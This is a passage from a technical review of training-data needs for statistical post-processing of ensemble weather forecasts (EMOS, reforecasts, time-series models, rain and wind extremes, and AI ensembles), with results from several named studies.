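The comparison used 50-member ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Five stations lie in plains, five in the mountain foreland and five in the mountains. Lead times ran from 12 to 72 hours in 12-hour steps, and the researchers fitted the models separately for each station and lead time.

On 8 March 2016 the European Centre refined the horizontal grid of its ensemble. A finer grid changes the model's terrain height and therefore its temperature bias, so the researchers expected this upgrade to reduce the value of old training data more than most upgrades do. They built three data sets around the date of the upgrade, each with up to four years of training data.

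| Data set | Training years of the smooth model | Test period | When the upgrade happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2010 to March 2014 | March 2014 to March 2016 | After the test |
| B | March 2012 to March 2016 | March 2016 to March 2018 | Between training and test |
| C | March 2014 to March 2018 | March 2018 to March 2019 | Halfway through the training years |

The three window schemes moved through the test period and needed a new fit every day, which came to 731 fits per station and lead time in data set A, compared with one for the smooth model.

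The plain window gave unstable coefficients. At Innsbruck, for forecasts 36 hours ahead, they showed a seasonal cycle with extreme outliers, and the coefficients for the same date could differ considerably between successive years. The coefficients for σ were less steady than those for μ, as expected, since the spread coefficient is hard to learn. At Hamburg the ensemble mean needed little correction in any season, so β₁ should have stayed near 1 all year. The plain window's coefficients still fluctuated there, with no clear seasonal pattern. The extended window and the smooth model gave steady, nearly identical coefficient curves at both stations.

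The steadier coefficients also gave better forecasts. The median improvement in CRPS over the plain window was about 3 to 5% for the extended window and the smooth model. In data set A the gain was largest at the mountain stations. In data set B it persisted in the plains and the foreland, but neither scheme did better than the plain window in the mountains. In data set C, when about half of the earlier data came from the new version, most of the gain at the mountain stations returned.

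The upgrade explains the loss in data set B. Forty days after it, the plain window contained only forecasts from the new version, while 324 of the 364 cases in the extended window still came from the old one. The smooth model was trained only on the old version, and its results varied most between stations and lead times. A forecaster in daily operation could refit the smooth model every month, so leaving it unchanged for two years probably made it look somewhat worse than necessary.

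The regularised window gave disappointing results. It gained a little skill in the plains and foreland but lost skill in the mountains, and some of its coefficients were slow to follow the seasons. The use of a single BFGS step may be responsible. BFGS first moves in the direction in which the score falls most steeply, and for temperatures around 15 °C the score is about 15 times as sensitive to the slope β₁ as to the intercept β₀. One step therefore changes mainly the slope, even when the intercept needs the correction. In a reply to the journal's referees, Lang (2019) reported that a version with three steps a day behaved more like the plain window, with smaller losses in the mountains and smaller gains elsewhere.

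The referees also asked about the days just after the upgrade, so Lang examined Altdorf, the station where the model's terrain height had changed most, by 47.4 metres. Air usually cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so this change alone would shift the forecasts by roughly 0.3 °C. In the plain window, the coefficients moved no more during the first 40 days than during the rest of the year. Ordinary noise in a 40-day fit was large enough to hide the adjustment to the new model.

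Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) tested the same schemes on daily rainfall in *Supplement of Remember the past*. They doubled the window to 80 days, because a station may go for weeks without rain, and modelled transformed amounts with a normal distribution censored at zero. The extended window and the smooth model again did best, with the extended window slightly ahead in data set C.

Lang and colleagues conclude that the plain window may be good enough when less than a year of data is available, and that the multi-year schemes are better once the record is longer. They limit the second conclusion to the upgrade they studied, and other model changes or ensembles could give different results. The European Centre also made smaller changes to its model during these nine years, which apparently did not harm the multi-year fits. The sample is small, however, with fifteen stations, only five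 of which lie where the upgrade mattered most.

### Reforecasts

Reforecasts remove the difficulty at its source, because they supply many years of training cases from one model version.

The European Centre tested the value of reforecasts before it began producing them for its medium-range ensemble. Hagedorn (2008), in *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts*, describes the experiment. The centre ran the model version in use in late 2005 with 15 members from 14 weekly start dates, 1 September to 1 December, in each of the 20 years from 1982 to 2001. To correct a forecast, the researchers fitted the four-coefficient EMOS model separately at each station, using reforecasts from the five weeks centred on the forecast date in all 20 years, which gave 100 cases. They also tried windows of three and seven weeks, and found five a reasonable size.

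They applied the coefficients to the real temperature forecasts for 250 European stations on 91 days in autumn 2005. The corrected forecasts for four to five days ahead were as skilful as the raw forecasts for one day ahead. At longer lead times the correction extended skill by about two days.

Much of this gain does not require reforecasts. For the first few days, EMOS fitted to the last 30 days of ordinary forecasts did nearly as well. At longer lead times it fell far behind, and no longer improved significantly on the raw ensemble. Hagedorn suggests three reasons:

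- The training data for a ten-day forecast are nine days older than those for a one-day forecast, so a recent change in the weather pattern may be missing.
- The random part of the error grows with lead time, so the forecaster needs more cases to find the bias underneath it.
- Long-range forecasts issued on consecutive days tend to share their errors, whereas weekly reforecasts are practically independent.

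*Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts* (Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker, 2008), a parallel study of 439 stations in North America, reached the same conclusion. The last 30 days of data were adequate for short lead times, but longer lead times benefited from more data. Correcting only the average bias gave 60 to 80% of the total improvement. The study also corrected an American model from about 1998, whose raw forecasts were at best as skillful as the long-term climate average. After correction with 20 years of weekly reforecasts, its forecasts were better than the raw forecasts from the European Centre's much newer model.

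Using 25 years of daily reforecasts instead of 20 years of weekly ones supplied nearly nine times as many runs but improved the American forecasts only a little. For temperature, about a hundred well-spaced cases from the right season therefore seem nearly enough. Rain forecasts benefit from larger samples, as Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) report in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*.

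The main drawback is computing time. Running 51 members, as in the real forecasts, for 18 past years would have taken 918 runs per weekly start date. The European Centre tried smaller sets. Cutting the members from 15 to 5 made the results worse mainly at longer lead times, while cutting the years from 20 to 12 made them worse at short lead times as well. In 2008 it therefore chose 18 years with 5 members, which takes 90 runs per start date.

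Later sets are larger. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) uses the benchmark set EUPPBench, which has 4,180 reforecasts of 11 members from 1997 to 2017 and 730 daily forecasts of 51 members from 2017 and 2018. Researchers can therefore train a method on reforecasts and test it on real forecasts. *ENS-10* (2022), another public set, covers 20 years with two start dates a week and takes up about 3 terabytes. Its documentation warns that the centre changes its model often and that users cannot usually combine reforecasts from different versions, so each new version needs a new set.

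Reforecasts also differ from real forecasts in ways that affect the fit, such as the number of members. If the members are random draws from the same distribution as the real weather, with variance V, the squared error of the mean of m members averages V(1 + 1/m), which is 1.20V for 5 members and 1.02V for 51. Suppose the forecaster computes S² by dividing by m − 1, fits d to 5-member reforecasts with c = 0, and applies it to 51 members. The predictive variance will then be 18% too large and the intervals 8% too wide. Dividing by m instead would make the variance 44% too large, although the choice of divisor doesn't matter if the ensemble size stays the same.

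The reforecasts in the 2005 test also started from a less advanced analysis than the real forecasts did. They used a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made with an older method of combining observations with a model. The real forecasts therefore probably had smaller errors in the first days, and coefficients from the reforecasts would not suit them perfectly. This may be one reason why recent forecasts compete so well with reforecasts as training data at short lead times.

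### Correcting the coefficients for a model change

A centre that cannot afford reforecasts might instead calculate how the upgrade changes the coefficients. Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, tried this on a simpler relative of EMOS that corrects a single forecast y to α + βy. Its coefficients are

β = σₓ/σ_y and α = x̄ − βȳ,

where x̄ and σₓ are the mean and standard deviation of past observations, and ȳ and σ_y those of the past forecasts. An upgrade leaves the observations alone, so the forecaster needs only the mean and standard deviation that the new model's forecasts would have had.

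Suppose the observations average 10 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the old forecasts average 9 °C with a standard deviation of 4.2 °C. Then β is 0.95 and α is 1.43. If the new model's forecasts average 9.5 °C with a standard deviation of 4.1 °C, β should be 0.98 and α should be 0.73. With the old coefficients, the corrected forecasts would be about 0.5 °C too warm on average, even though the new model is better.

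To estimate the new mean and standard deviation, Demaeyer and Vannitsem use response theory, which describes how the averages of a chaotic system shift when someone changes its equations slightly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the upgrade as an extra term in the equations of the old model.
2. Follow each old forecast with the tangent linear model, a linearised version of the equations that tracks small differences between two runs. With the extra term included, it gives the approximate difference that the upgrade would have made to that forecast.
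3. Average over many forecasts to obtain the changes in the mean and variance.
4. Put the new mean and variance into the formulas for α and β.

They tested this on a small simulated atmosphere with 20 variables. One version of the model represented reality, a second had a friction coefficient 20% too high, and a third, the upgrade, halved that error. The coefficients fitted to the old model failed completely on the upgraded one. For lead times of up to four days, the calculated coefficients did almost exactly as well as coefficients fitted to forecasts from the new model. After that, a few old forecasts produced enormous differences, and the number of runs needed for a stable average grew exponentially. This did not matter in the simulated atmosphere, because by then even the right correction no longer helped.

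The old coefficients failed in Demaeyer and Vannitsem's experiment, but data from before an upgrade remained useful at most of the stations in Lang and colleagues' comparison. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Demaeyer and Vannitsem estimated the coefficients from a million simulated forecasts, so noise was negligible and reducing it further could not make up for any mismatch between the two versions. With 40 real days the noise is large, and older data can reduce it enough to make a moderate mismatch worth accepting.

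Rerunning the new model for only 20 past cases takes little computing and gave good coefficients in the same simulated atmosphere. Demaeyer and Vannitsem acknowledge that their approach cannot really compete with that. Their approach also requires a tangent linear model and an upgrade that is small and can be written as a formula, which would be hard for a change of grid like the one in 2016. They have not yet applied the idea to a full weather model or to EMOS coefficients.

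### Adding recent errors to a long fit

Another approach keeps the long record and lets the latest forecasts correct whatever it gets wrong. In a two-stage hybrid, the forecaster first fits a detailed model to a year or more of data, which gives a mean μ₁ and a standard deviation σ₁ for every day. The forecaster then treats these two numbers as if they were a raw ensemble, and fits

N( a + bμ₁ , c + dσ₁² )

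to the latest 40 days. The 2021 study of wind speed and power that called 40-day windows a solid protocol worked in this way. If the long fit is still right, the best coefficients are a = c = 0 and b = d = 1, and the short window only adds noise. If an upgrade has introduced a new bias, a removes most of it within a few weeks.

For the intercept a alone, estimating the extra stage from 40 independent days adds σ²/40 to the expected squared error, and skipping the stage adds the square of the long fit's bias. With σ = 2.5 °C, the stage helps if that bias is more than about 0.4 °C and increases the error otherwise. At stations where the long fit is usually good, the forecaster could use a longer second window or apply only part of the correction.

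Time-series versions of EMOS use recent errors differently. A forecast that was too cold yesterday is more likely than not to be too cold today, and these models estimate from the long record how much of an error carries over. Jobst, Möller and Groß (2024), in *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing*, start from the smooth model but replace the splines with sines and cosines:

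f₀(t) = α₁ sin(2πt/365.25) + α₂ cos(2πt/365.25) + α₃ sin(4πt/365.25) + α₄ cos(4πt/365.25),

and likewise for the other three curves. This makes 20 coefficients in all. Let μₛ(t) be the resulting mean for day t, and r(t) the observation minus μₛ(t). The simplest extension is then

μ(t) = μₛ(t) + η + τ₁(r(t−1) − η) + … + τₚ(r(t−p) − η),

where η is the average error and the τ's are the shares that carry over from the last p days. Statisticians call this an autoregressive process. If p = 1, η = 0 and τ₁ = 0.3, and the observation was 2 °C above μₛ yesterday, the forecaster raises today's mean by 0.6 °C. The search estimates all the coefficients together by minimising the CRPS, and p is usually 1, 2 or 3.

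Jobst and colleagues tested two refinements. One adds a GARCH term, which widens the distribution after days with large errors. The other, SAR-SEMOS, applies the autoregressive process to the standardised errors, r(t) divided by the day's σ, so an error of a given size counts for more on a day when σ was small.

They fitted these models to forecasts from 2015 to 2019 at 283 German stations and tested them on 2020 forecasts made one to five days ahead. They also compared the models with ordinary EMOS on a 30-day window and with AR-EMOS, an older method that models each ensemble member's errors in a 90-day window and uses another 30 days to set the width. The intervals have a nominal coverage of 96.1%.

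| Method | Training data | CRPS (°C) | Logarithmic score | Coverage | Average width (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | None | 1.165 | not given | 74.7% | 4.94 |
| EMOS | 30 days | 1.007 | 2.183 | 90.1% | 6.41 |
| AR-EMOS | 90 + 30 days | 0.943 | 1.952 | 93.4% | 6.44 |
| Smooth model | 5 years | 0.908 | 1.880 | 95.3% | 6.69 |
| Smooth, autoregressive | 5 years | 0.902 | 1.885 | 94.7% | 6.46 |
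| Smooth, autoregressive, GARCH | 5 years | 0.902 | 1.906 | 93.9% | 6.28 |
| SAR-SEMOS | 5 years | 0.890 | 1.865 | 94.9% | 6.40 |

Most of the gain came from the long record and the seasonal curves. The smooth model lowered the CRPS by 10% compared with EMOS, and SAR-SEMOS lowered it by a further 2%. The GARCH version gave the narrowest intervals, but its coverage and logarithmic score were worse than those of the smooth model, which does not use recent errors.

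SAR-SEMOS improved on the smooth model by 4% one day ahead, 3% two days ahead, 2% three days ahead and 1% at longer lead times. The gain declines because a forecast for five days ahead, for example, cannot use the errors of the four days in between, which have not yet been observed. The model has to predict those errors first, and its predictions shrink towards the average at each step. A 4% gain at one day corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.28 between errors on consecutive days.

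The same arithmetic limits an autoregressive term after an upgrade. If the upgrade adds a constant bias and the model carries over 30% of yesterday's error, the autoregressive term removes only 30% of the new bias, however long the bias lasts. A short second window would eventually remove nearly all of it. The autoregressive term is better suited to errors that last a few days, such as those from a persistent weather pattern.

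### Long static archives

These results favour long static archives more clearly than those of Lang and colleagues. The smooth model was significantly better than EMOS in about 85% of combinations of station and lead time. Its training data included the 14 months before the 2016 upgrade, yet it still outperformed EMOS by a wide margin four years later. Jobst and colleagues also note that weather services now commonly train on a fixed period instead of a moving one.

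But the 10% margin probably overstates the advantage. The comparison used a 30-day window for every lead time, although Möller and colleagues had found that forecasts for later days tend to need longer windows. With 30 cases for four coefficients, each station had 7.5 cases per coefficient, compared with about 91 for the smooth model. In ordinary regression, having only 30 independent cases would lower the coverage of a 96.1% interval to about 94%, so part of the shortfall to 90.1% comes from treating the estimated coefficients as exact. A predictive bootstrap might have recovered some of the lost coverage, but the comparison did not include one.

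A long archive also helps only if the statistical model allows for the seasons. With constant coefficients, Siegert and colleagues found that short windows gave the best CRPS near New York, even though upgrades to the weather model could not have made their older reforecasts less useful. Extending such a window to a full year mixes summer errors into the winter correction. The same data could have improved the forecasts if the coefficients had varied with the date.

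## How much data different variables, horizons and methods need

Temperature takes an informative value every day, so each day in a training window helps to fit the whole forecast distribution. For rain and strong winds, most days contribute much less. If it rains on one day in five, four-fifths of the observations in a window are zeros. When a forecast gives a 95% chance of a dry day and the day stays dry, the CRPS is close to zero for a wide range of coefficients, so that day hardly affects the fit. Dry days help to estimate how often it rains, but nearly all the information about amounts comes from wet days.

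If rainfall amounts on wet days follow an exponential distribution, the average estimated from k wet days has a relative standard error of 1/√k. Reducing that error to 10% takes 100 wet days, which means 500 days of data where it rains one day in five and 2,000 days where it rains one day in twenty. Real amounts often vary more than an exponential distribution allows, which raises both numbers.

Extremes are rare, so a short window may contain none. The table shows how many independent days a forecaster needs to estimate an event's frequency with a relative standard error of 20%.

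| How often the event occurs | Expected number in a 40-day window | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 2 | 20 | 25 |
| One day in 10 | 4 | 225 |
| One day in 40 | 1 | 975 |
| One day in 100 | 0.4 | 2,475 |

For an event that occurs on one day in 40, more than a third of 40-day windows contain no case. EMOS can still issue a probability for such an event, because it assumes a shape for the distribution and estimates the centre and width from ordinary days. The accuracy of that probability depends on whether the assumed shape is right, which cannot be checked from a window without extremes.

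### Five years for rain, or twenty days

Window lengths for the same variable can differ by a factor of ninety. Lakatos, Lerch and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, corrected European Centre forecasts for one to ten days ahead at stations all over the world, using data from 2002 to 2014. They fitted EMOS separately at each station, with window lengths that had come out best in an earlier study of the same forecasts:

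| Variable | Stations | Training window |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 4,388 | 365 days |
| Temperature | 4,160 | 720 days |
| Daily rain | 2,917 | 1,816 days |

The rain window is almost five years long because rain records contain so many zeros. The temperature window can be two years long because the model first removes the seasonal cycle. It fits a yearly sine curve to the observations and to each forecast in the window, then applies EMOS to the departures from these curves, so summer data distort a winter forecast less. The 365-day wind window holds about as many cases as the 43-day window that suited the Hungarian forecasts, because the Hungarian fit pooled ten cities and so had 430 cases.

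Pooling also explains most of the contrast with Africa. Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017), in *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, corrected forecasts for 132 stations in northern tropical Africa during the monsoon seasons of 2007 to 2014. Their EMOS model used nearly the same censored extreme value distribution as the global comparison, but they fitted it to all stations in a region together, using only the latest 20 days. The three regions supplied roughly 18, 36 and 71 observations a day, so a window held about 360 to 1,430 cases. The global windows held only 1.3 to 5 times as many. The African windows also fell almost entirely within the rainy season, when wet days are more common. Local fits in Africa needed longer windows and then gave very similar results.

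Neither choice produced much skill. The table gives the average CRPS, in millimetres, for one-day rain amounts. The climatological forecast consists of the amounts observed within two days of the same date in the previous 30 years.

| Region | Raw ensemble | Climatology | EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Sahel | 4.50 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| East Sahel | 2.63 | 2.08 | 2.15 |
| Guinea Coast | 6.99 | 5.28 | 5.25 |

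EMOS removed the large errors of the raw ensemble and was generally calibrated, but it hardly improved on climatology. Vogel and colleagues suspect that the weather models represent tropical thunderstorms too crudely. If the ensemble carries almost no information about tomorrow's rain, the best EMOS fit gives it almost no weight, and the forecast becomes an estimate of the climate from 20 days of data. Thirty years of observations give a better estimate. A longer training window could make EMOS as good as climatology in the East Sahel, but probably not much better.

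### Why longer horizons need longer windows

Hagedorn argued that long-range forecasts need more data partly because their errors are larger and consecutive forecasts share them. The earlier example with a drift of 0.02 °C a day shows roughly how large both effects are. The best window for a simple bias correction is 22 days if the daily errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and 39 days if it is 3.5 °C. If shared errors also multiply the variance of the average by four in the second case, the best window rises to about 62 days.

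Forecasts also have less skill at long lead times, so the same estimation error removes a larger share of it. Suppose that the ensemble mean explains 80% of the variance of the observations one day ahead and 10% ten days ahead. Estimating an intercept and a slope from 40 independent days adds about 5% to the error variance. The forecast then explains 79% of the variance one day ahead but only 5.5% ten days ahead, so estimation error removes nearly half of the ten-day skill. This is consistent with the longer windows that Möller and colleagues used for later forecast days.

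### Fitting EMOS to high winds

In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) fitted EMOS to 48-hour forecasts from the UK Met Office's global ensemble for 124 British stations, multiplying the CRPS of each case by a weight that grew with the observed wind. Compared with ordinary EMOS, this improved the CRPS by 26% on days with extreme winds. Over all days, it made the probabilities of extreme wind 18% worse, because it predicted gales far too often.

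The reason is that a weight based on the outcome makes the score improper. If gales occur on 10% of days and each gale counts three times, the lowest average score goes to a forecaster who announces 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by weighting wind speeds instead of days:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(t) − 1{t ≥ y} )² dt, over t from τ upwards,

where τ is the threshold of interest. It equals the ordinary CRPS after every speed below τ, forecast or observed, has moved up to τ. A calm day and a breezy one therefore count as the same observation, just as all dry days do for rain. With τ at a station's 90th percentile, nine days in ten only show that the wind stayed below it.

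Fitting EMOS by minimising the threshold-weighted CRPS improved that score on new data by about 0.8% for a threshold at the 80th percentile and 1.3% at the 90th. The ordinary CRPS became worse, by 3.6% for the truncated normal distribution with the 90th-percentile threshold. Minimising the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the weighted one kept nearly all of the gain and reduced this loss to 1.6%.

Wessel and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. They drew random sets of stations and fitted one model to each set, once with the ordinary score and once with the weighted score, repeating this 50 times. The weighted fit was consistently better only with enough stations. It needed more stations for the 90th percentile than for the 80th, and more with one year of data than with the full 21 months. It brought little benefit at single stations, which each had about 64 days above their 90th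 percentile. Random variation in so few cases can easily hide a gain of around 1%.

A forecast is tail calibrated above a threshold if observations exceed the threshold as often as the forecast probabilities imply, and if the exceedances are spread evenly over the part of each forecast distribution above it. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel and three co-authors tested a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. They used 72-hour forecasts for 124 British stations and a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceeded. They minimised the average CRPS plus five times the penalty, and tried three versions of the penalty. The table shows the change on new data compared with an ordinary EMOS fit, with improvements as positive numbers.

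| Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall miscalibration | −0.3% | +17% | −10% |
| Tail miscalibration | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |

The 187% loss in overall calibration was small in absolute terms, and smaller than the gain in the tail. The percentage is large because ordinary EMOS was already well calibrated overall. The forecasts still became slightly too wide on ordinary days, and their CRPS worsened by almost 5%. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave two-thirds of the improvement in the tail with almost no loss elsewhere, which makes it the better choice for most users.

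More flexible models did not solve the problem. The researchers trained the same neural network 100 times from different random starting points. All 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were well calibrated for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated. The training set held up to 79,000 cases but only about 2,000 exceedances, an average of 16 per station, which was evidently too few to determine the tail. The researchers also wanted to study higher thresholds but had too little data.

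### EMOS against more flexible methods

EMOS makes strong assumptions, so it needs only a few coefficients. Isotonic distributional regression assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher observations. It estimates the probability of exceeding each threshold and requires that this probability never fall as the forecast rises. The method needs no distribution family and handles the zeros in rain records without special treatment.

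Rain forecasts need more training data. For daily rain at the airports of Brussels, Frankfurt and Zurich and at London Heathrow, a moving window of 720 days was at or near the best length for EMOS. Isotonic regression used the whole archive, about 2,500 to 3,000 days at three airports and 1,500 in London. Restricting the training data to the right season did not help, because the harm from the smaller sample outweighed the benefit of matching the season. The EMOS window was much shorter than the 1,816 days of the global comparison, perhaps because it rains often in north-western Europe.

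Statistical theory explains why flexible methods need more data than EMOS. With n training days, the squared error from estimating a fixed number of coefficients, as in EMOS, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas for isotonic regression it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(2/3). Eight times as many days therefore reduce the first error to an eighth but the second only to about a quarter. However, more data does not remove the error EMOS makes when the true relation is not linear or the distribution has a different shape from the one assumed. EMOS therefore tends to perform better with short records, and a flexible method can perform better once the record is long enough that its estimation error is smaller than the error from EMOS's wrong assumptions.

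Neural networks have the same need for data. In their 2026 study *Improving the sharpness*, Ágnes Baran and Máté Mihalina tested several networks on European Centre temperature forecasts for 122 stations up to five days ahead. They trained some on all of 2017 and kept them fixed for 2018, the test year. They retrained another, the small network mentioned earlier, every day on the latest 40 days.

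| Forecast | CRPS (°C) | Coverage of 96.2% interval | Average width (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.198 | 69.6% | 4.36 |
| One network, all of 2017 | 0.949 | 94.4% | 6.61 |
| One network per station, all of 2017 | 0.957 | 93.6% | 6.56 |
| Smaller network, latest 40 days | 1.009 | 96.2% | 7.87 |

The moving window gave almost perfect coverage, but its intervals were 19% wider and its CRPS 6% worse than those of the network with a full year of data. A penalty on wide intervals narrowed them to 7.08 °C, lowered the coverage to 94.5% and slightly improved the CRPS to 1.004 °C.

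The small network also had a simpler structure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training period. Overfitting does not seem to be the main cause of the small network's weaker scores, because its CRPS rose by 6% from training data to new data, compared with 11% for the large network. The 40-day window held at most 97,600 cases, about a ninth of the year's data, and Baran and Mihalina had to choose a network small enough for it. The moving window therefore appears to have reduced accuracy mainly by ruling out the larger network.

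### Five months of a new AI ensemble

A new forecasting system has only a short record of forecasts. The European Centre's AI ensemble went into routine operation on 1 July 2025, so Kocsis and Baran had only its first 153 days to compare it with the physics-based ensemble. They started from 16,367 stations and kept the 9,246 where at most 5% of the dates lacked data. Their 60-day window gave each local wind speed fit 15 cases for each of its four coefficients, compared with 7.5 for the 30-day window, which had proved unstable for forecasts more than ten days ahead.

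Even with 60 days, a few extremely strong winds in the window could ruin a fit, and the search then returned a large negative location μ and a large scale σ. This probably happens because, when μ is far below zero, the truncated normal is almost an exponential distribution with mean σ²/|μ|. The pairs μ = −50, σ = 10 and μ = −200, σ = 20 both give a mean wind of about 2 metres per second and nearly the same probabilities, so the CRPS barely distinguishes them. An exponential distribution also has a heavier tail than an ordinary truncated normal, so it can fit a window containing a gale better, and the search can move to very large values of |μ| and σ.

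Such a fit is useless for the next forecast because it hardly responds to the ensemble. With μ = −50 and σ = 10, raising μ by 4 metres per second increases the mean of the distribution by less than 0.2. Kocsis and Baran's remedy is to add 0.1% of the sum of the squared coefficients to the total CRPS over the window, but only when the absolute values of the four coefficients add up to more than 50. An intercept of −60 would add 3.6, enough to move the search back towards moderate values when the CRPS is nearly flat.

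They also compared EMOS with quantile regression, which estimates 50 quantiles of the wind speed without assuming a distribution. Each quantile depends on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the ensemble through smooth curves. This method has far more coefficients than EMOS, so they grouped the stations into 100 clusters every day and pooled the data within each, which gave about 5,500 cases per cluster.

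On the 79 test days, from 13 September to 30 November, both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than a climatological forecast made from the latest 50 observations at each station. Correcting them with either EMOS or quantile regression made the forecasts significantly better than climatology up to day 11. EMOS had a lower CRPS than quantile regression up to day 7, but the difference was significant only for the first three days with the physics-based ensemble and the first four with the AI ensemble. Kocsis and Baran suggest that EMOS benefited from having few coefficients, which allowed a separate fit at each station.

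Quantile regression was better calibrated than EMOS at every lead time tested. It was also significantly better for the lowest 5% quantile throughout, and for the highest 5% after the first week, when EMOS fell further behind with each additional day. The result for high winds is consistent with the thin upper tail of the truncated normal distribution. These results favour EMOS for average accuracy a few days ahead and quantile regression for estimating the chance of strong winds ten days ahead.

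The raw forecasts of the two ensembles differed by about 4% in CRPS, perhaps partly because the AI model has a 30-kilometre grid and the physics-based model a 9-kilometre one. EMOS narrowed this gap, leaving the physics-based forecasts significantly better only up to day 4 and on day 15, and the AI forecasts slightly but not significantly better from day 5 to day 12. The AI ensemble's developers had earlier found its raw wind forecasts better than the physics-based ones in the northern extratropics and the tropics, using a longer period in 2024 and other stations. The size of the gap remaining after EMOS is uncertain because the test data cover only one autumn.

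When the European Centre upgraded both ensembles on 12 May 2026, the first operational version of the AI ensemble had run for 315 days. That is shorter than the 365-day window for wind in the global comparison, and it does not cover a full cycle of the seasons. A model that changes every year can never supply enough of its own live forecasts to fill a 1,816-day window for rain.

Reforecasts can supply more data for fitting EMOS, and AI models make them easier to produce. According to Kocsis and Baran, the AI ensemble produces forecasts ten times faster than the physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy. But an AI model's forecast for a date in its training data may be more accurate than a real forecast would be. EMOS coefficients fitted to such cases would then give distributions that are too narrow. Reforecasts are therefore safe to use only for years that the developers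 kept out of the AI model's training data.

### Two other uses of EMOS with AI ensembles

Some methods need almost no training data. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) compared one such method with EMOS on global temperature and rain forecasts from 2022 to 2024. The forecasts came from the European Centre's AI ensemble, Google DeepMind's GenCast, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with machine learning.

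In its simplest form, the method starts from the ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles and moves both outwards by the same amount, the padding. Each time an observation falls outside the interval, the padding grows by 0.9 of a fixed step, and each time it falls inside, the padding shrinks by 0.1 of a step. One miss therefore balances nine hits, which pushes the long-run coverage towards 90%. If η is the step size, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from 10% by exactly

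(final padding − initial padding) / (ηT),

which goes to zero as T grows, provided that the padding stays bounded. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors and however the model changes.

Coverage came to within one percentage point of the target in days and to within 0.1 points after about a month. These must be averages over many places, because 30 forecasts at one place can only give coverage in steps of 3.3 points. EMOS generally improved the calibration of the raw forecasts too, but the conformal intervals matched the target almost exactly at all levels. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for the EMOS coefficients might have given a stronger baseline.

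The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over all days. On days with extreme temperatures, coverage improved but still missed the target, and for extreme rain the improvement was marginal. The method adjusts only the width, so it leaves any bias in place, and it hardly changed the CRPS. It suits forecasts whose centre is already right. EMOS is more useful at weather stations, where the local bias is often the largest error.

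A short record can also be enough for a modest correction. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) combined temperature forecasts from the European Centre's AI ensemble and the Met Office's high-resolution ensemble for the United Kingdom, at 130 sites and one to five days ahead. They trained EMOS on October 2024 alone and tested it from November to January. They fitted each site and lead time separately, so each fit had at most 31 cases for estimating four coefficients.

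The blend gave 80% of the weight to the better ensemble at each lead time and 20% to the other. Even without EMOS, it was more accurate than either ensemble alone at every lead time, although the AI ensemble was the better of the two only on day five. EMOS improved the AI ensemble about as much as it improved a physics-based ensemble. Correcting the ensembles before blending raised the overall accuracy, and so did correcting the blend afterwards.

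A month of data is enough to estimate a constant bias, but October data give no information about how the bias changes by January. A moving window would have kept the coefficients up to date, so the test probably understates what EMOS could contribute.
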